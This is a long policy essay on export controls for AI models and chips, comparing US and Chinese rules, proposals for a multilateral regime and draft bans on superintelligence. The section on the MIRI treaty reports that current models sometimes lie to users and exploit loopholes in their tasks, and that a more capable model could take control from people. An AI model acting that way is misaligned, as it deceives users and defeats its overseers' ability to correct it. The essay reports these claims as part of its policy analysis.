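Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a foreigner using Fable inside the United States. This would be a deemed export only if it involved a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. A Fable user sees only the model's replies, not its weights or architecture.

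Commerce could answer that repeated access to a model might amount to a release if enough of its answers pass on its abilities. In a technique called distillation, a developer asks someone else's model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay counters with the example of object code, the form in which computers run programs and companies usually sell them. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. If slow and difficult extraction does not count as a release for software, it is hard to see why it should for an AI model.

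The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised the possibility that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to make a listed item. This avoids the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But Commerce had required a licence for the models themselves, without identifying any listed item they would help someone make.

Duncan (2026) reported that on 18 June a bipartisan group of House members asked why the government had acted and whether other companies should expect the same. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

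By then Commerce had eased its restrictions in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 returned with additional safeguards on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Later that month Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American institutions.

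Commerce had shown that it could withdraw a closed model worldwide in an evening, because Anthropic controlled access to every copy. No control list has ever worked so fast. But other developers can't tell from a letter naming two products whether their next model will need a licence. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish the technical parameters that worry it under a temporary classification, which would give all developers the same test.

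The speed also creates diplomatic problems. At the G7 summit in June, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them. Foreign customers who share his concern could choose models they can download and run themselves, and the best of those are mostly Chinese.

### China's draft

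China's leading developers publish much of what American companies keep secret, so a Chinese export control on models has to deal directly with open weights. On 16 October 2026 the ministries of commerce and of science and technology issued Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to a catalogue of technologies that exporters may not send abroad or may send only with a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that the catalogue is separate from China's dual-use controls. Beijing has used the catalogue for bargaining power before. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, it added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold it to an American company.

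The entry for large models covers more than 4E091 did. Besides weights, it includes source code, architecture design, key checkpoints (versions saved partway through training) and methods for making training or use more efficient. ChinaTalk (2026) explains that an exporter would need a licence if the model meets any one of three thresholds:

- at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute
- at least two trillion parameters, which are the same thing as weights
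- a place in the global top ten

China's commerce ministry says it drew on international practice, and the first threshold is the same as the American one. No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached that threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Four Chinese models did pass the size threshold: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8.

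Size and compute come apart because many large models use only a small share of their weights for each token. The name of one of the Qwen models, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, indicates 2.4 trillion weights, of which 95 billion are active at a time. If Alibaba trained it on 32 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek used for V4 Pro, the compute would be:

6 × 95 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If the model used all its weights for every token, the same training would take about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well over the threshold. Chinese developers have less compute, which gives them a strong reason to build models that use only some of their weights for each token. A size limit therefore covers models of theirs that a compute limit misses. They could avoid the size limit by stopping just short of two trillion weights, though Alibaba said in September that it planned models with five to ten trillion.

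The top-ten test is the vaguest. It counts public evaluations of overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency "or others", and it does not specify a ranking body. A fairly weak model could qualify because it is popular, or stop qualifying when a competitor releases something new. Developers would have to keep checking the rankings to classify their models, whereas a chip manufacturer can classify a chip from its data sheet.

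Training data could also bring a model under export control. The Straits Times reads the draft as restricting large models only if developers trained them on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information whose leak could endanger security or the economy. ChinaTalk and Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a briefing by a Beijing law firm, treat the use of important data as a separate entry. On their reading, even a small model might need a licence because of its training data. The draft makes an exception if important data is no more than 0.1 per cent of the total and the developer meets several other conditions.

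The Chinese ministry disagrees with Lutnick's letter about remote access. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints its answers to reporters, in which it says that serving foreigners through an API, an app or a website would not be an export of the model's technology. Installing the model on servers abroad would count as an export, though a Chinese company using its own foreign cloud could get an automatic licence. Companies that publish their technology as open source could also get one. The controls would not cover anything already public, as Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* also reports.

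The comment period ended on 15 November. Two days later Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the new entries as a draft, and on 20 November Akin wrote that their scope remained unsettled. Since 16 October, however, companies have been legally required to register with the commerce ministry before selling a listed technology abroad, licensing it for use there or letting a foreign owner take control of it. The requirement covers exports that had begun but were not complete, according to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026).

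The duty to register a change of ownership would apply to a deal like Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore. The two companies agreed on the sale in December 2025, but a Chinese security review later forced them to reverse it. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which, according to ChinaTalk, may refer to publishing open-source models. The ministry will therefore know much more about what Chinese developers send abroad by the time it decides on the final entries.

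### Kimi K3 under both tests

Kimi K3 shows how far the two lists disagree. Moonshot AI released it on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the full weights by 27 July. It took first place on a major coding leaderboard, above Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which was a first for a Chinese model, according to the National Law Review. If both the American entry and the Chinese draft had been in force that month, they would have treated it as follows:

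| Question | US entry 4E091 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ FLOP? | No | No |
| At least two trillion parameters? | No such test | Yes |
| In the global top ten? | No such test | Yes, for coding |
| Could Moonshot send the unpublished weights to a foreign company? | Yes | Only with a licence |
| Could it publish the weights? | Yes | Yes, with an automatic licence |
| Could others pass on the published weights? | Yes | Yes |
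| Could Moonshot send its unpublished training methods abroad? | Yes | Only with a licence |

Kimi K3 might have fallen under American jurisdiction if Moonshot had trained it abroad on Nvidia chips, but entry 4E091 would not have covered it because it used at most about a fifth of the required compute. Even if it had used enough, the exemption for published weights would have applied within two weeks.

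China's draft would have covered the model twice, but it would also have given Moonshot an automatic licence to publish the weights. A Chinese developer would still have to apply before publishing, whereas an American developer could publish its weights under 4E091 without telling anyone. The ministry could also later stop granting automatic licences for the strongest models. In the meantime, the draft gives companies a reason to publish large models before it becomes final.

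### What a licence can't call back

If Beijing did stop approving open releases, it could withhold future models but could not recall those already released. Users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times, and about 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, build on them. The United Arab Emirates based its K2 Think model on Qwen, and Singapore's SEA-LION moved to a Qwen base. These copies would keep working whatever the Chinese government decided, just as PGP kept working after American prosecutors began investigating its author.

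Published methods are equally hard to take back. The open literature describes the design that lets a developer train a two-trillion-weight model with modest compute, as well as many ways of making training cheaper. Entry 4E091 did not necessarily cover the architecture of even a closed model. China's draft covers unpublished methods, but a rival who learns that such a method works may rediscover it.

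Skills can also spread through distillation, without anyone copying the weights. Anthropic has repeatedly accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting abilities from its models in this way. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to about four gigabytes of text, or a five-hundredth of a two-terabyte set of weights. A limit designed to stop the weights from leaking over six months would let that text through. The new model has its own weights, so whether an entry like 4E091 covered it would depend on the compute used to train it, however much it had learned from a controlled model.

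Developers can block accounts that seem to be collecting answers for training, but they can look much like ordinary heavy users' accounts. A government could require licences for access, as Commerce did in June, but this would restrict every foreign customer to stop a few. A distilled model may do well on questions like those its developer asked but fall short on others, so restricting access could still slow a competitor down.

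### What a delay is worth

An older open model is no substitute for someone who needs an ability that only the newest closed models have. Supporters of model controls can therefore accept that published weights cannot be recalled and still want to withhold the next closed model. Very few companies can train such a model, and in June a single letter was enough to take two such models offline.

The delay lasts until someone publishes an equally capable model. In July 2026 the US government's evaluators at CAISI judged GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about six months earlier. In May they had judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier. With a lag of six to eight months, a model comparable to Fable 5 could become available for anyone to download between December 2026 and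 February 2027. Kimi K3 ranks above Fable 5 on a coding leaderboard, which suggests that the wait could be shorter for some skills, though one ranking may be a poor guide to performance on less familiar work.

A head start of six to eight months can be valuable in cybersecurity. If a power company can use Mythos 5 before attackers have anything similar, it can find and repair flaws in its own systems. The approvals of 26 June followed this logic, but they went to American organisations, and a hospital in Germany runs much of the same software. The benefit also depends on how quickly defenders work, since a flaw found in July but not fixed by February will still be there when attackers get a comparable model.

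The same delay is less useful against threats that a software patch can't fix. If a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, eight months would be enough to tighten the screening of DNA orders or stock some medicines, but probably not to develop and distribute a new vaccine. American officials would also have to repeat the process for every new generation of models, and they can send such letters only to companies subject to American law. If Moonshot or Z.ai published an equally capable model first, withholding the American model would mainly keep it from its developer's own customers.

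## What would a Wassenaar-style regime for AI need?

A government gains little by withholding a chip or a model if another supplier sells the buyer something equally good. Governments faced this problem with nuclear, chemical and missile technology before Wassenaar began, and they formed three groups to deal with it. An AI regime could borrow from those groups and from Wassenaar, but several of its parts would be new.

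### Four existing regimes

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) began in 1975, a year after India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The Australia Group followed in 1985, after Iraq made chemical weapons from ingredients bought partly from Western companies. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) dates from 1987 and covers missiles and drones that could carry such weapons. According to a June 2026 backgrounder by SIPRI, these three regimes and Wassenaar are all informal groups that decide by consensus, and many non-members also use their control lists. The regimes differ in membership and in how much they require of members.

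| | Wassenaar | NSG | MTCR | Australia Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 42 | 48 | 35 | 42 states and the EU |
| Russia a member? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| China a member? | No | Yes, since 2004 | No | No |
| If another member has refused the sale | Notify afterwards | Consult first | Consult first | Consult first |
| Rule for the most dangerous exports | Each state decides | Most buyers must accept international inspections | Strong presumption of denial | Refuse if meant for a weapons programme |

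None of the four regimes has its own inspectors or can fine a member. The NSG comes closest to having inspectors, because its members require most countries to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) before supplying them.

### Who has to belong

A regime would need the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, whose companies supply chips, memory and EUV machines. It would also need Japan, whose companies make other essential chipmaking machines and most of the light-sensitive coatings. These five governments could control most of the hardware.

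Taiwan belongs to none of the four regimes, because most governments do not recognise it as a state. In late 2022, CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* proposed a coalition that would include Taiwan, Singapore and Israel, which all have important chip industries but are outside Wassenaar. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", a few weeks after China, and an AI regime could admit it under a similar formula.

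Countries that host data centres are harder to fit in, because the older regimes are made up of producers. The United Arab Emirates buys its AI chips from abroad, but it becomes a supplier when its data centres rent them out. If hosts stay outside the regime, buyers can still get around the controls by renting chips there. If hosts join as full members, each can block decisions that would hurt its data centre business. They could instead promise to follow the rules without getting a vote, as some non-members do with the MTCR, but they would expect something in return.

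### What goes on the list

The existing regimes mostly list an item because of what it can do. A missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres is in the MTCR's stricter category whoever buys it. With AI chips, the danger depends on how many the buyer has and how it uses them. A single H100 in a hospital is not a concern, but 20,000 in one building can train a very capable model. An AI list would therefore need entries for total computing power as well as for individual chips, and would have to cover rented chips. BIS's threshold of 12 million TPP for remote access is the nearest existing example.

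The MTCR's two categories would suit AI fairly well. Members could refuse EUV machines and very large clusters by default, and leave smaller orders to each government's discretion. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes going further back in the supply chain, with a register of lithography machines, chip-design software, supplies such as ultra-pure gases and the masks that carry circuit patterns, and the equipment that joins memory to processors. Few companies make these goods, so officials could track them more easily than millions of finished chips. But the same goods are also used to make chips for phones and cars, whose makers would have to do the paperwork.

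Many governments would need new laws before they could apply such a list. Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein pointed out in *Authority for Plurilateral Controls and a Multilateral Export Control Regime Are Needed* (June 2023) that most allied governments can control little beyond what the regimes list. With some exceptions for weapons of mass destruction and arms embargoes, they cannot restrict an unlisted item because of its destination, buyer or use. Wolf ran the licensing side of BIS from 2010 to 2017, and Weinstein studied technology competition with China at Georgetown University.

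They propose ten standards for plurilateral controls, which a group of willing states adopts without waiting for a whole regime to agree. Each government would have the legal power to quickly restrict exports of unlisted goods and exports to particular buyers or countries. It would also have civil and criminal penalties for violations, and enough staff to enforce the controls. Governments would coordinate their licensing policies, share declassified intelligence, and make trade easier among states that meet the standards. They would also promise not to use the controls to protect their own industries. The standards are not specific to AI, but an AI regime could hardly work without them.

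### Three years and nine doublings

Wassenaar's members can take up to three years to add an item to their lists. Suppose they start negotiating an entry for AI models that match the best of the day on some measure of capability, such as the length of the programming tasks a model can complete. If that measure doubles every four months, there are nine doublings in three years:

36 months ÷ 4 months = 9 doublings

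2⁹ = 512

By the time the entry took effect, the best models would score about 500 times the threshold. The models that first worried officials would have spread without controls for three years, and the entry would cover many ordinary products.

This calculation is very sensitive to its assumptions. Three years is the slow end of the range for Wassenaar, and a recent doubling time may not last. Some measures cannot grow this way at all, since a test score cannot go above 100 per cent. A model that completes tasks 500 times as long isn't 500 times as dangerous either. The result also depends on what the list measures:

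| What the entry measures | Assumed growth | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Doubles every four months | 512-fold |
| Capability | Doubles every eight months | 23-fold |
| Compute of the largest training runs | Four to five times a year | 64- to 125-fold |
| Speed of the best chip | Doubles every two years | 2.8-fold |

Control list entries for chips go out of date much more slowly than entries for models, which is a good reason to base the regime on hardware.

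Better training methods create the opposite problem. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that developers need less and less compute to reach a given capability, so a fixed compute threshold gradually lets through more capable models. Members would have to lower the threshold to keep catching dangerous models, even as they raised other limits to release outdated chips. They suggest that an expert panel adjust the threshold whenever tests show that developers have reached the same performance with less compute. They cite the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its compute thresholds without passing a new law.

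Temporary listings would also help. They let a government control an item immediately while it seeks agreement abroad, though they don't make other governments agree. BIS has a classification for this purpose, which it used in January 2020 for AI software that picks out objects in satellite images. The listing was supposed to last a year, but BIS extended it repeatedly because no international entry had replaced it.

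### Consensus or votes

If a two-thirds majority could add an item to Wassenaar's lists, blocking it would take 15 of the 42 members instead of one. In *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), Wasil, Barnett and colleagues compared Wassenaar with four other security agreements and found that bodies relying on consensus risk gridlock. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, has a 41-state executive council that takes most decisions by a two-thirds vote. The IAEA reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology and fills the other 22 by election. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could similarly give the leading AI states permanent seats or extra voting power.

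Voting has a drawback in a regime with very few suppliers. If the other members outvoted the Netherlands on lithography machines, it could leave, and the regime would lose control over the only maker of EUV machines. Governments whose companies bear most of the cost will probably insist on a veto over those companies' products, whatever the formal rule. A more realistic improvement would be to stop members from blocking controls on goods they do not make.

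Governments can also get around consensus by reinterpreting the rules on their own. After the United States failed to persuade the MTCR's other members to relax the rules for large, slow drones, it announced in July 2020 that it would treat these drones as part of the less restricted category. An AI regime would need a way to deal with members that do this or that work against the group. The OPCW, for example, suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 because it had failed to meet its obligations.

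### Respecting each other's refusals

In the 1990s China launched Project 909, a programme to build its own chip industry. According to CSIS, companies from Japan, the Netherlands and Germany sold it sensitive chipmaking equipment while American officials were still discussing whether to license sales by American companies. Wassenaar's rules allow such sales, and those American companies lost the business.

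The other three regimes have a stronger rule. If France has refused to sell a listed item to a buyer, another member must consult France before approving essentially the same sale. That member can still approve it after hearing France's reasons. This rule is weaker than CoCom's veto and would be a reasonable minimum for AI.

However, buyers could get around the words "essentially the same". If Japan refused a company 20,000 chips, the company could order 5,000 from each of four other countries, or rent them through a subsidiary. None of these transactions would match the one Japan refused. To catch them, members would have to record refusals by buyer and ultimate owner, and add up what each buyer already has.

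They would also have to share refusals much faster than Wassenaar's 60-day limit, because a training run could finish before the notice arrived. In 60 days, a tenant with 20,000 chips like those in our imaginary laboratory could perform about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly twice Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's training compute.

### Chip registers and customer checks

Governments can't add up a buyer's chips without records that Wassenaar has never required. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose three kinds. Manufacturers would report how many advanced chips they make and who buys them. Each chip would have a unique identifier, and its owners would record every transfer. Cloud companies would check the identity and purpose of customers who want large amounts of computing power, much as banks check their customers to prevent money laundering.

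The records are most useful in combination. If factories report making 100,000 chips and data centres report having 91,000, inspectors know to look for the other 9,000.

Self-reporting has failed badly when nobody could check it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and Wasil and colleagues describe how the Soviet Union, while a member, ran a secret biological weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff. Other governments learned the scale of the programme only when two of its scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992. A chip register would therefore need some independent checks.

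Companies and governments will object to sharing this much. A chip register would reveal Nvidia's customers and, indirectly, how much computing power each army and intelligence agency has. Governments can also use licensing data against other countries. SIPRI notes that China's export controls on critical minerals have given it a much more detailed picture of which foreign companies depend on its products. As a compromise, a small secretariat could hold the full register and tell members only when the figures don't match, though members would have to trust it to keep the data secret.

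### Who punishes a breach?

All four regimes rely on each government to punish its own exporters, and have no penalties for governments themselves. US law partly fills this gap by imposing sanctions on foreign companies that spread missile technology covered by the MTCR. The treaty bodies, the IAEA and the OPCW, are not much stronger. They can report serious violations to the UN Security Council, but Russia used its veto there to protect Syria. The United States and China also have vetoes, so this route would be useless against the two leading AI powers.

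An AI regime could instead punish violators by cutting off supplies. Data centres need new chips every few years, and chip factories constantly need spare parts and servicing. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest denying offenders future components and export privileges, and fining cloud companies that fail to check their customers. They cite a $1.3 billion penalty that the US Treasury imposed on TD Bank in 2024 for similar failures. Such fines would work on companies in member states. A cut-off would work on most importing countries, but not on the suppliers, which could retaliate in kind. If the United States broke the rules, the other members would have to restrict its access to Dutch machines or Korean memory, which is hard to imagine.

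### What outsiders get

A country with no advanced chip industry has little reason to police its data centres for other countries. Wasil and colleagues found that successful agreements offer members benefits in return for cooperation. For example, the IAEA helps its members with nuclear power and medicine, and the OPCW supports peaceful chemistry. The obvious benefit to offer in an AI regime would be reliable access to chips and models.

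Washington's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 made that access look much less reliable. Within days, delegates at the G7 summit and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick were discussing whether "trusted partners" could use the restricted models, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies. The European Commission wanted access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic lets selected organisations use the model to find flaws in their software. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked for a say in the rules. He told Axios, in *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), that partners should apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed".

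None of these governments appears to have publicly demanded a binding guarantee, and none has received one. Axios noted that the Commerce Department could withdraw access again whenever it chose. In September the administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before American officials had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. By 11 October it had reportedly reversed the request (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). Other countries will not give up much for a promise of access if a close ally's access can change twice in a few weeks.

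Leicht's *Import Imperatives* recommends that middle powers spread their risks by combining their own less advanced models with several separate deals for the best foreign ones. *Australia shouldn’t try to build its own frontier AI. Here’s why*, from the United States Studies Centre, argues that Australia cannot afford to compete at the frontier and should try to influence how Washington shares its models. *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026), in Chicago Policy Review, argues that American policy is moving toward giving foreigners weaker versions. Netscape's foreign customers likewise got weaker encryption in the 1990s.

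The United States does offer its partners some hardware benefits. In late June, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. In August, the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, as PYMNTS reported in *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). A regime could build on this by promising that members can get chips without individual licences and will have several months' notice before any restriction on models. In return, members would keep the registers and check their customers.

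### A suppliers' club aimed at China

These requirements depend on whom the regime is meant to restrain. One option is a new CoCom, in which the United States and its allies agree to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of China. CSIS proposed a regime of this kind in 2022, calling for members to share information, notify each other before exporting, and enforce the rules together. Wolf and Weinstein want a fifth regime, alongside Wassenaar, for countries with similar security and human rights concerns. They called an earlier version "COCOM's Daughter".

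The best argument for a small club of allies is that its members would control nearly everything China needs. China's lithography industry supplies only about 1 per cent of the country's needs, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, written in spring 2026. The allies could also share intelligence that they would never give to Russia, and change the control list in months. Without an agreement, each ally has a reason to sell whatever the others withhold. CSIS warned in 2022 that companies in Japan, South Korea and Europe might redesign their products without American parts to escape American rules.

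Wolf and Weinstein answer three common objections. The first is that officials lack the staff, and they reply that legislatures should pay for more because every alternative will eventually cost more. The second is that there is no agreed purpose, and they reply that the allies should write one. They take the third, the fear of Chinese retaliation, more seriously, but argue that countries can soften the retaliation by acting together, as they did when China put pressure on Lithuania.

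Retaliation remains the biggest obstacle. In 2025, ASML earned 27 per cent of its revenue in China and about 16 per cent in the United States. After the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia that year, China's response disrupted supply chains so badly that Honda had to shut factories in Mexico. CoCom's members had much less to lose, because the Soviet Union was never such an important customer.

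Allies also doubt that Washington would keep its side of the bargain. Members of Congress have proposed the MATCH Act, which would extend American restrictions on chipmaking machines to allied suppliers. CSIS says foreign governments may see it as an order rather than a negotiated agreement. The Dutch and Japanese governments both introduced controls on items outside Wassenaar's list in 2024 or earlier, so CSIS seems to overstate their legal limits when it says they cannot do this. They may still need slow and unpopular legislation to go further. BIS has restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings and lost many of its experienced negotiators. SIPRI observes that the administration has used export controls as bargaining chips in trade talks with China, so a Dutch minister could reasonably fear losing ASML's sales for a policy that Washington might trade away the following year.

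### A regime with China inside

The other option is to treat China as a fellow supplier and aim the controls at third parties, such as terrorist groups or governments that want AI for biological weapons. China's relations with the existing regimes suggest that this would be difficult but not impossible.

China joined the NSG in 2004 and applied to the MTCR the same year. The MTCR's members, worried about China's missile exports, did not admit it. China also held five rounds of talks with Wassenaar, the last in 2008. SIPRI says China applied to join Wassenaar too, but the application stalled. However, a diplomatic source in Vienna told the South China Morning Post that China had "never actually applied", in an article The Star republished as *Wassenaar Arrangement*. The diplomat's account fits better with a 2015 study in which the campaign group Saferworld judged that China was unlikely to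 apply until the MTCR had admitted it.

China's view of Wassenaar is mixed. In 2022 its foreign ministry accused "certain countries" of trying to turn the regimes into "a new COCOM". Yet China has taken some of its controls, including those on drones, from Wassenaar's list, and its arms control white paper of late 2025 describes the regimes favourably. SIPRI suggests that members review China's applications, in the hope that China would then bring its controls closer to international standards.

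The best argument for including China is that it now supplies the models and chips the regime would have to control. A group of American allies could not stop a Chinese company from publishing model weights or selling Huawei chips to a third country. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that Chinese models can already do most of what Fable 5 does, so foreign users have a supply that American controls cannot restrict. China's progress could also weaken Wassenaar's own lists, because members consider whether an item is available outside the group when deciding whether to control it.

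Rivals have cooperated in this way before. The United States and the Soviet Union were both among the NSG's seven founders because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. For more than 15 years, the United States worked with the Soviet Union in the NSG while using CoCom to deny it computers. A club of allies for chips and chipmaking machines can therefore exist alongside a wider regime for the most dangerous models.

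China's record in the NSG gives reasons for caution. After joining, it built more reactors in Pakistan, which does not accept inspections of all its nuclear facilities, and claimed that an earlier agreement allowed them. It has also used the consensus rule to keep India out since 2016. The nuclear comparison is weak in one respect, because the superpowers guarded their weapons designs, whereas Chinese companies publish their best models to win users abroad. Beijing would have to decide that some models are too dangerous to give away before a wider regime could control them.

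## What would a ban on approaching advanced AI forbid, and can the line be drawn?

Even an export control regime that included China would leave each member free to train whatever it liked at home. A capability ban would remove that freedom. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out the most detailed plan for such a ban, with a draft treaty of 15 articles and a commentary on each. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about advanced AI for about two decades.

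### The draft treaty

The treaty is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which the paper defines as any AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Engineers cannot tell from a model's weights what it will try to do, and current models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts to stop them. The paper warns that a far more capable model with such faults could take control from people, who would then have no chance to correct the mistake. If models learn to do AI research themselves, the time left to prevent this could shrink to months or a few years.

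Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt, and they don't claim that extinction is certain. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38 per cent put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million would reject most of the treaty, however well it was drafted.

Its main limits are numerical:

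| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Training a new model | Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Over 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Only at a declared, monitored site |

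The imaginary laboratory with 20,000 chips would pass 10²² FLOP after 21 minutes and the training limit of 10²⁴ after about 35 hours. That limit is a hundredth of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the American and Chinese lists of controlled models. By the authors' count, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. DeepSeek's V3 used about three times that amount, and its V4 Pro at least nine times.

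A developer training a model in the middle band would have to show officials all the code and data beforehand. Inspectors from the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and officials could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

Older models have a separate limit because many of them are already public. The authors accept that nobody can stop people from running weights they have downloaded, but think governments can prevent large modifications.

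Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. Sixteen would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. For comparison, the American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies has a threshold of about 750 H100s. Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than sixteen H100s and move it to a declared site. The owners could keep their chips and use them over a network. Officials would track each new chip from the factory to its data centre. They would normally approve sales to members and refuse sales to outsiders, so the ban would include an export control.

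Limits on computing power would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to build more capable AI with less of it. The draft therefore forbids or restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across many small sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips and ways of making them. Members could not fund, teach or publish research that officials classified as prohibited.

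The ban would still let people use existing chatbots and let companies develop AI for particular jobs, such as diagnosing disease or finding new materials. Officials could exempt self-driving cars, medical technology and safety testing, even from the 10²⁴ limit. The United States and China would run the treaty together, each with a veto, and it would last until researchers had a track record of several years in solving the problem of control. Those proposing the treaty think that could take decades.

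They acknowledge their proposal's weaknesses. They call their numbers guesses, and their definition of AI may be broad enough to include spellcheckers. Members would give up useful technology, and the United States would give up its lead. They also say that banning research is normally a bad idea and that governments are not yet worried enough to sign.

### A ban in one sentence

A much looser proposal has attracted far more support. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), published on 22 October by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would be lifted only once scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported the decision. Early signatories included Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey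 Hinton, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, later put the total at over 50,000, including five Nobel laureates. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, stressed that they were asking for a global ban, whereas a 2023 letter had asked for a temporary pause.

A short note with the statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The statement does not mention FLOP, chips or inspectors, and it does not specify who would decide when scientists agree or how much public support is enough. That is reasonable for an open letter, and its brevity probably helped people with very different politics to sign it, but a government could not enforce it as written. A developer could truthfully deny that its latest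 model was superintelligent until it had already built one that was.

The two proposals would therefore forbid very different things. The statement would allow a company to train a model with a thousand times GPT-4's compute if the result still fell short of superintelligence, while the draft treaty would forbid using even a tenth of GPT-4's compute. People who call a ban on superintelligence easy or impossible often don't say which kind of ban they mean.

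### Four ways to draw the line

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much compute went into it. They chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. By the time anyone has measured a forbidden ability, the forbidden model exists, and a thief needs only a copy of the file. A ban therefore needs a substitute that officials can check in advance, and each candidate makes mistakes in both directions:

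| Measure | When officials can know it | Harmless model it could forbid | Dangerous model it could allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | A large model for one branch of science | A model made with unusually efficient methods |
| Parameters | Before training | A huge model with little training | A small model with a lot of training |
| Benchmark scores | After training | One that has memorised the test answers | One with a skill that no test covers |
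| Evaluations of dangerous abilities | After training, or partway through | One that only repeats textbook knowledge | One whose worst abilities the testers fail to find |

Counting parameters is the easiest method and the worst. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, has 70 billion and learned from about 15 trillion. The usual formula gives their training compute:

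GPT-3: 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

Llama 3.1 70B: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Llama is smaller than GPT-3, but it used 20 times as much compute and is far more capable. A limit of 100 billion parameters would forbid GPT-3 and allow Llama, while the draft treaty's compute limit would allow GPT-3 and forbid Llama.

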